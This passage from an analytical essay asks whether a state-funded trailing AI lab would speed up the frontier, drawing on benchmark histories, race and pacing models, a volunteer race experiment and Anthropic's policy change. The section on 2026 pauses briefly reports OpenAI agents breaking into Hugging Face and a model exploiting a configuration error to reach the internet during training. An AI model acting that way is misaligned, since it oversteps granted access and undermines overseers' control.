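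OpenAI disputes that the code red produced the model. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months". She said that the code red helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Other executives said that outside testers had been using the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, observes that this would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red. The company has an obvious interest in appearing calm, but its account fits the other evidence on timing. According to Goldman, Altman had already written in his memo that a model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

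Even if The Verge is right about the date and Simo is wrong, the code red moved the release by at most 20 days, since the original date was also in December. It can't have had much effect, if any, on when GPT-5.2 first existed. If unreleased models count, OpenAI may not have lost the lead in November, though Google presumably also had Gemini 3 for some time before releasing it.

Simo confirmed that more resources had gone to ChatGPT in general, and described a code red as a way to "marshal resources in one particular area". The effect on the frontier is unclear. Some of the staff and chips may have gone into training, but postponing work on agents, which is close to the centre of current research, could have slowed OpenAI's progress. The emergency was also short. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman soon found the damage smaller than he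 had feared and expected to end the code red in January.

Public scores from the following months are inconclusive. The best score rose by 5.1 points in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 6.6 points over the next four months, to GPT-5.5 Pro. This looks like a slight acceleration, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is six points wide. The next model to lead, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came nearly seven weeks later and raised the best score by less than one point.

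The closest parallel to R1 in 2026 is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. It scored 157.3, about five points below Claude Fable 5 and at a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed four months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6, eight days after Kimi K3. Nobody can train such a model in eight days, so Kimi K3 could at most have affected when Anthropic released it. Claude Opus 5 also scored slightly less than Claude Fable 5, so it did not raise the best public score.

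### Seventeen changes of lead

Looking only at individual episodes might miss the constant pressure on companies to hurry because they always have close rivals. The record since 2024 does look like a fierce race. The lead on the ECI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Before that, GPT-4 led for about a year. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

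These counts are for models, however, and a new leading model can come from the company that already led. Epoch AI's score table also has 17 new leading models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. In eight of those cases OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times in a little over two years.

The lead would also change often if the companies ignored each other. Suppose three companies improve at the same steady rate, and each releases a model every 21 weeks, seven weeks after the company before it. Each new model takes the lead and keeps it for seven weeks, but the frontier rises at the same rate as it would with only one of the companies.

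The rate of growth doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The line doesn't bend when R1 or Gemini 3 appears, but that doesn't show that rivals make no difference. If every company has been under pressure the whole time, the 14 points a year already include the effect of that pressure. Nobody can observe the line that the frontier would have followed without it (L₀ in the formula for marginal capability).

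A small effect would also be very hard to detect. If a new follower sped up the leaders' progress by a tenth, from 14 to 15.4 points a year, the frontier would be 1.4 points higher after a year than it would otherwise have been. That difference is usually smaller than the error on a single leading model's score.

The best argument that competition speeds up progress is the acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Claude 3 Opus had taken the lead from GPT-4 that February, and faster progress is roughly what Vickers's race model predicts when a follower closes the gap.

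Epoch AI notes that the change also roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. If several companies learned a new method at about the same time, the frontier would rise faster and the companies would move closer together, but neither trend would have caused the other.

Reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Models without reasoning also began improving faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year ending with Claude 3 Opus, but by 11 points in the following year, which ended with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 18 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, which could account for much of the gain.

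That doesn't explain why OpenAI was willing to pay for such a large training run. It may have wanted to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google, in which case competition moved the frontier by leading OpenAI to use more compute. It may just as well have planned the run while GPT-4 was comfortably ahead, because its researchers expected larger models to be better. The timing is slight evidence that the run wasn't a response to Claude 3 Opus, since two months would have been very little time to train a better model. Public scores can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

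### An experiment on people who fall behind

Companies do not run controlled experiments on how they compete, so some researchers have used volunteers instead. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online, each of whom played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant.

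In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, or both won 50 each if they tied.

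At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds and won had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the experiment supported neither. Players with a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe less often than those with a maximum of 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who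 were behind chose it more often.

This result is fragile. It is only just statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it excludes that move (p = 0.113). It also seems to disappear for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, since the coefficients imply that being further ahead made these players slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

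The game's rules, and not only a fear of falling behind, could also explain the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe for the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. A real developer that trails badly can still cause an accident.

Copying the opponent was a more robust pattern. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if their opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this association doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

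The experiment is mainly a reason to worry about how a state lab itself would behave. If ministers judge its director by how close the lab is to OpenAI, the director might cut back on testing to catch up, although testing is a large part of the lab's purpose. The government could reduce this temptation by basing the lab's funding on its safety results rather than its closeness to the leading companies. The leaders' behaviour in the game is mildly reassuring, because players who were ahead and playing safely tended to keep playing safely. But the volunteers faced one opponent for a few rounds with small sums at stake, and their accidents harmed nobody else, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company with billions of dollars invested will treat a public lab.

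### Followers that governments paid for

OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot all had products that could take customers from rivals, and the rivals' reactions were mostly about customers. Google feared for its search engine, and Altman's code red was about ChatGPT. These episodes don't show how a leading company would react to a lab that sells nothing. In the race models, such a lab gives the leader no competitive reason to speed up. It is still unknown whether any leading company has changed its plans because of a publicly funded model.

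Past publicly funded models were too weak to test properly how leading companies react to a follower. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. It scored 111.7 on the ECI, slightly below a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than 14 points below GPT-4. The Swiss model Apertus was never close to the frontier either. Even if the leaders ignored both models, they might still react to a state lab six months behind them.

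A model like R1 from a government lab would be a better test, but a statement from the leading company would still not be enough, as Altman's post about moving up releases shows. The most useful evidence would be the company's internal plans from the weeks before and after the lab released its model. The lab would probably have advanced the frontier if the company had enlarged its next training run or moved chips from serving customers to research, but not if it had only changed a launch date.

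## What a trailing lab does when the leaders slow down or stop

If the leading companies stop improving their models and a state lab keeps improving its own, the lab can reach the frontier without speeding up. After that, any further improvement to its best model advances the frontier.

### How long catching up takes

If the leaders stopped, a lab that was a year behind them would catch up in a year only if it kept improving as fast as before. It would probably slow down, because some of its progress came from copying the leaders, and each month there would be less left to copy.

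Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, allows for this. In the simplest version, if the follower's own research adds b points a month and the gap is G when the leader stops, the gap t months later is

(G + b/δ)e^(−δt) − b/δ,

which reaches zero after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/b) months.

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 ECI points a month and the lab is 6.25 points behind. Each month the lab gains 0.625 points from its own work and closes 10% of the gap by copying, which adds another 0.625 points, so it stays five months behind. If the leader stops, the lab catches up in 10 ln 2 months, or about 7.

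For any lab that was keeping pace before the halt, the catch-up time depends only on its lag and on how much of its progress came from copying:

| Lag before the halt (months) | No copying | Half from copying | Four-fifths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 17 | 24 |

At a given lag, the lab that copies least catches up soonest, and that is also the lab with the strongest scientific case.

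In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, so the twelve months are an assumption, not a prediction. In the model, these figures imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. The follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, which a large public supercomputer could plausibly supply.

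However, Gan's follower keeps adding compute. A lab with one fixed machine would depend on better algorithms, and there would be fewer of those if the companies had stopped looking for them. If the lab in the example made only half as much progress of its own after the halt, it would need 11 months instead of 7.

Once the lab catches up with the leaders, it advances at its own pace. In the original example, the frontier would be about 3 points above the leaders' level a year after they stopped, and 11 points above it after two years. The lab might not stay ahead once the companies resumed. In one of Gan's simulations, a leader waits 36 months while the follower overtakes it. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting, because its compute has kept growing and its research is much faster. In that case, the lab would have advanced the frontier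 during the pause without bringing the final milestone forward.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that only slows down stays ahead if it still advances at least as fast as the lab does through its own research. In the example, if the leaders halved their speed to 0.625 points a month, the gap would shrink towards zero but never close. At a quarter of their old speed, they would lose the lead after 11 months.

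In Gan's full scenario, the follower's own research is weak, so the leader keeps its lead as long as it puts about 0.86% of its compute into capability research. But the best common rule in Gan's model of racing companies allowed only 0.06%. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a leader held to 0.06% loses its lead after 13.6 months if a follower is outside the rule. The slowest and safest schedule for the companies therefore works only if everyone near the frontier follows it.

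A follower that takes the lead does less harm if it works more safely. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If both then continue to the final milestone, the probability of catastrophe is 94%, even when the leader has paused for as long as it can without losing its lead. If their safety research is equally productive, the probability is 62%. Both figures depend on the scenario's very pessimistic starting point, but the difference between them is a fair argument for a state lab over most other followers, provided that the state lab is better at safety.

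### A follower that cuts a pause short

In Gan's model, the leader stops for a set time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when a profit-seeking company would choose to stop. In their model, two companies each choose a speed of development between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

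A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. What the companies do depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

| Effective hazard | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
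| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither company can improve on alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, and it then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses.

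Suppose the leader stops at a point that is three months of full-speed progress above the threshold, and safety advances at half that speed. Safety then needs six months to catch up. A follower twelve months behind the leader is still six months behind at that point, so it has no effect on the pause. A follower four months behind catches up with the leader after four months, and from then on the pause depends on both developers.

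In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the follower now stops too, and both wait for safety. A state lab with orders to keep improving its models might carry on, in which case the frontier would start moving after four months instead of six.

If the lab overtook a company that was holding back, the company would have a reason to resume even if the lab sold nothing. In this model, the danger depends only on the more capable developer, so the company could train up to the lab's level without adding risk, and holding back would no longer reduce the danger. In reality, a second developer at the same level probably does add some danger, which weakens the argument but doesn't remove it. The race models, in which a lab without customers gives leaders no competitive reason to hurry, did not cover this case.

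A longer lead doesn't always make a company more willing to pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leader finds stopping immediately less attractive if the follower slows down, presumably because it has a larger lead to lose by waiting.

They also consider companies that can hide their progress. If a new model becomes visible only after a delay of L months, a company that breaks the pace can build up a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts. A four-month delay, the time between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, gives a two-month lead if safety again advances at half speed (g = 0.5). When the danger is low, pacing fails whatever the delay. When it is moderate, pacing continues only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high enough, pacing can continue with any delay.

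Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A state lab would make pacing easier to sustain if it published its training plans and scores promptly. Hammond's lab, in a data centre cut off from outside networks, could make pacing harder to sustain, because companies would have to guess how far the lab had got.

The lab's safety research could also help. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 1 to 0.8, so pacing would become possible at lower levels of danger. Companies that pace advance exactly as fast as safety does, so the frontier would rise a fifth faster while they paced. Most people who want a slower frontier would probably accept that, since safety would be keeping up.

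### Anthropic's condition for pausing

At least one leading company has made its willingness to pause depend on its competitors. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

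Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to take some measures whatever others do, and to take further ones only when it is confident that "other relevant AI developers" are taking them too. The July version keeps this reasoning.

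The change may be smaller than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also changed the policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a danger threshold, since reaching one could trigger a costly pause.

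It is unclear whether Anthropic or another company would count a state lab as a competitor. A lab with strong protections and no products is not the sort of developer Anthropic says it is worried about. But its models might be dangerous if someone stole them, and a later government might use them differently. A company that didn't want to pause could also use the lab as an excuse.

At present, a state lab's response to one leading company slowing down or stopping would rarely matter, because each leading company already has a closer competitor than any likely state lab. The response would matter most if the companies agreed to stop together, because the lab might then be the only developer near the frontier still training larger models. A government could prevent that by promising in advance that its lab would stop when the companies did.

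### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies briefly paused some of their work this year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

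In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models about four weeks later, on 23 October. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

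Four weeks is too short for a trailing lab to catch up. In the simplified example, the gap would have shrunk only from 6.25 points to about 5.2, even if every leading company had stopped at once. OpenAI also soon resumed its work. In early December, it expanded developers' access to its Astra models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

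These were individual companies' responses to their own security failures, not attempts at pacing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Fudenberg and Koh write that Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

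By late November the companies still had no common limit. Altman said then that he hoped the field could agree on one, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. So no pause in 2026 has tested what a trailing lab would do, but anyone planning a lab to open in 2028 should allow for a longer pause.

### A rule that keeps the lab behind

A government could legally require the lab to stay a fixed time behind the leaders, for example by forbidding it to train a model better than the best one of twelve months earlier. While the leaders advance, this rule keeps the lab a year behind. If they stop, the limit rises to the level of their best model after twelve months, and the lab may then match that model but not surpass it.

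Another version would require the lab to stay a fixed number of ECI points below the best model, such as 15. If the leaders stopped, the lab would have to stop soon after, and the gap would remain.

Limiting the lab's compute is easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips before training starts, but it doesn't keep the lab behind indefinitely. Suppose the lab may use a tenth of the compute in the leaders' largest run. If the leaders stop and algorithms still improve threefold a year, the lab matches that run's effective compute after about two years, or after one year if algorithms improve tenfold. Slowing the lab's research achieves even less. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens Gan's catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

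A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. ECI scores are imprecise, and the lab can't know a model's score before training it, so it would have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop well short of the limit.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare base models, before post-training, by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, although almost three years and more than 25 ECI points separate them. Under a perplexity rule, a lab allowed to match GPT-4 could build something close to GPT-5.2.

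OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that companies should have to report how much AI speeds up their own research. Regulators could use these reports to help estimate how fast the leaders are moving, but the lab could not learn from them how good the best internal model is.

The lab may not need to know how capable the companies' unreleased models are. If it never trains a model better than the best one a company has released, it can't be ahead of the frontier, because unreleased models can only raise the frontier. When companies keep better models secret, this rule is stricter than it needs to be, so the lab may end up further behind than anyone intended. The lab could match the best released model but would then have to stop, like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

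### Putting the lab under the companies' limits

A government could also hold the lab to the same limits as companies. If a law or treaty stopped training above some level, the lab would stop too. Its researchers could keep studying their existing models, or train others of the same strength in different ways. Most of the experiments that justify the lab would still be possible.

The lab's decision is simplest when the limit binds everyone. If a pause is voluntary, the government would have to decide which companies' decisions the lab should follow. It would make little sense for a state lab to stop training because one company had misconfigured its network, as OpenAI did in September. If all the leading companies stopped because they thought their next models were too dangerous, the lab would need a very good reason to continue.

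Someone other than the ministry that funds the lab would also have to check that it had stopped. Gan shows why this check matters more during a long pause. If both sides stop but keep adding compute, the gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts again closes it faster. In the main scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who visited the lab once a year could therefore miss the entire catch-up. A lab whose compute stayed fixed would pose less of a problem, since its catch-up time would not shrink.

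### MAGIC, a public lab alone at the frontier

Some people want a public body to lead AI development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on training models above a set amount of compute, except at a single secure international facility. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as the initial cap, and a lower threshold above which companies would have to show that their models were safe.

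That cap is about a twentieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Miotti recognises that it would have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the original cap would match GPT-4's effective compute in less than three years.

Under this plan, the law makes the companies stop but exempts the public lab, MAGIC. Any progress above the cap would be MAGIC's own, so its supporters can't argue that it is unable to advance the frontier. They rely on other safeguards. MAGIC would be isolated and heavily guarded, and it would build more powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that this was safe. It would also have no reason to rush, because it would have no competitors.

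MAGIC would still add more capability than a cap with no exemption would allow. But the frontier would probably be far lower than under the present race, at least for some years. A country that already had a trailing lab when it signed such a treaty would have to hand the lab over to MAGIC or keep its training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what the Swiss team used for Apertus.
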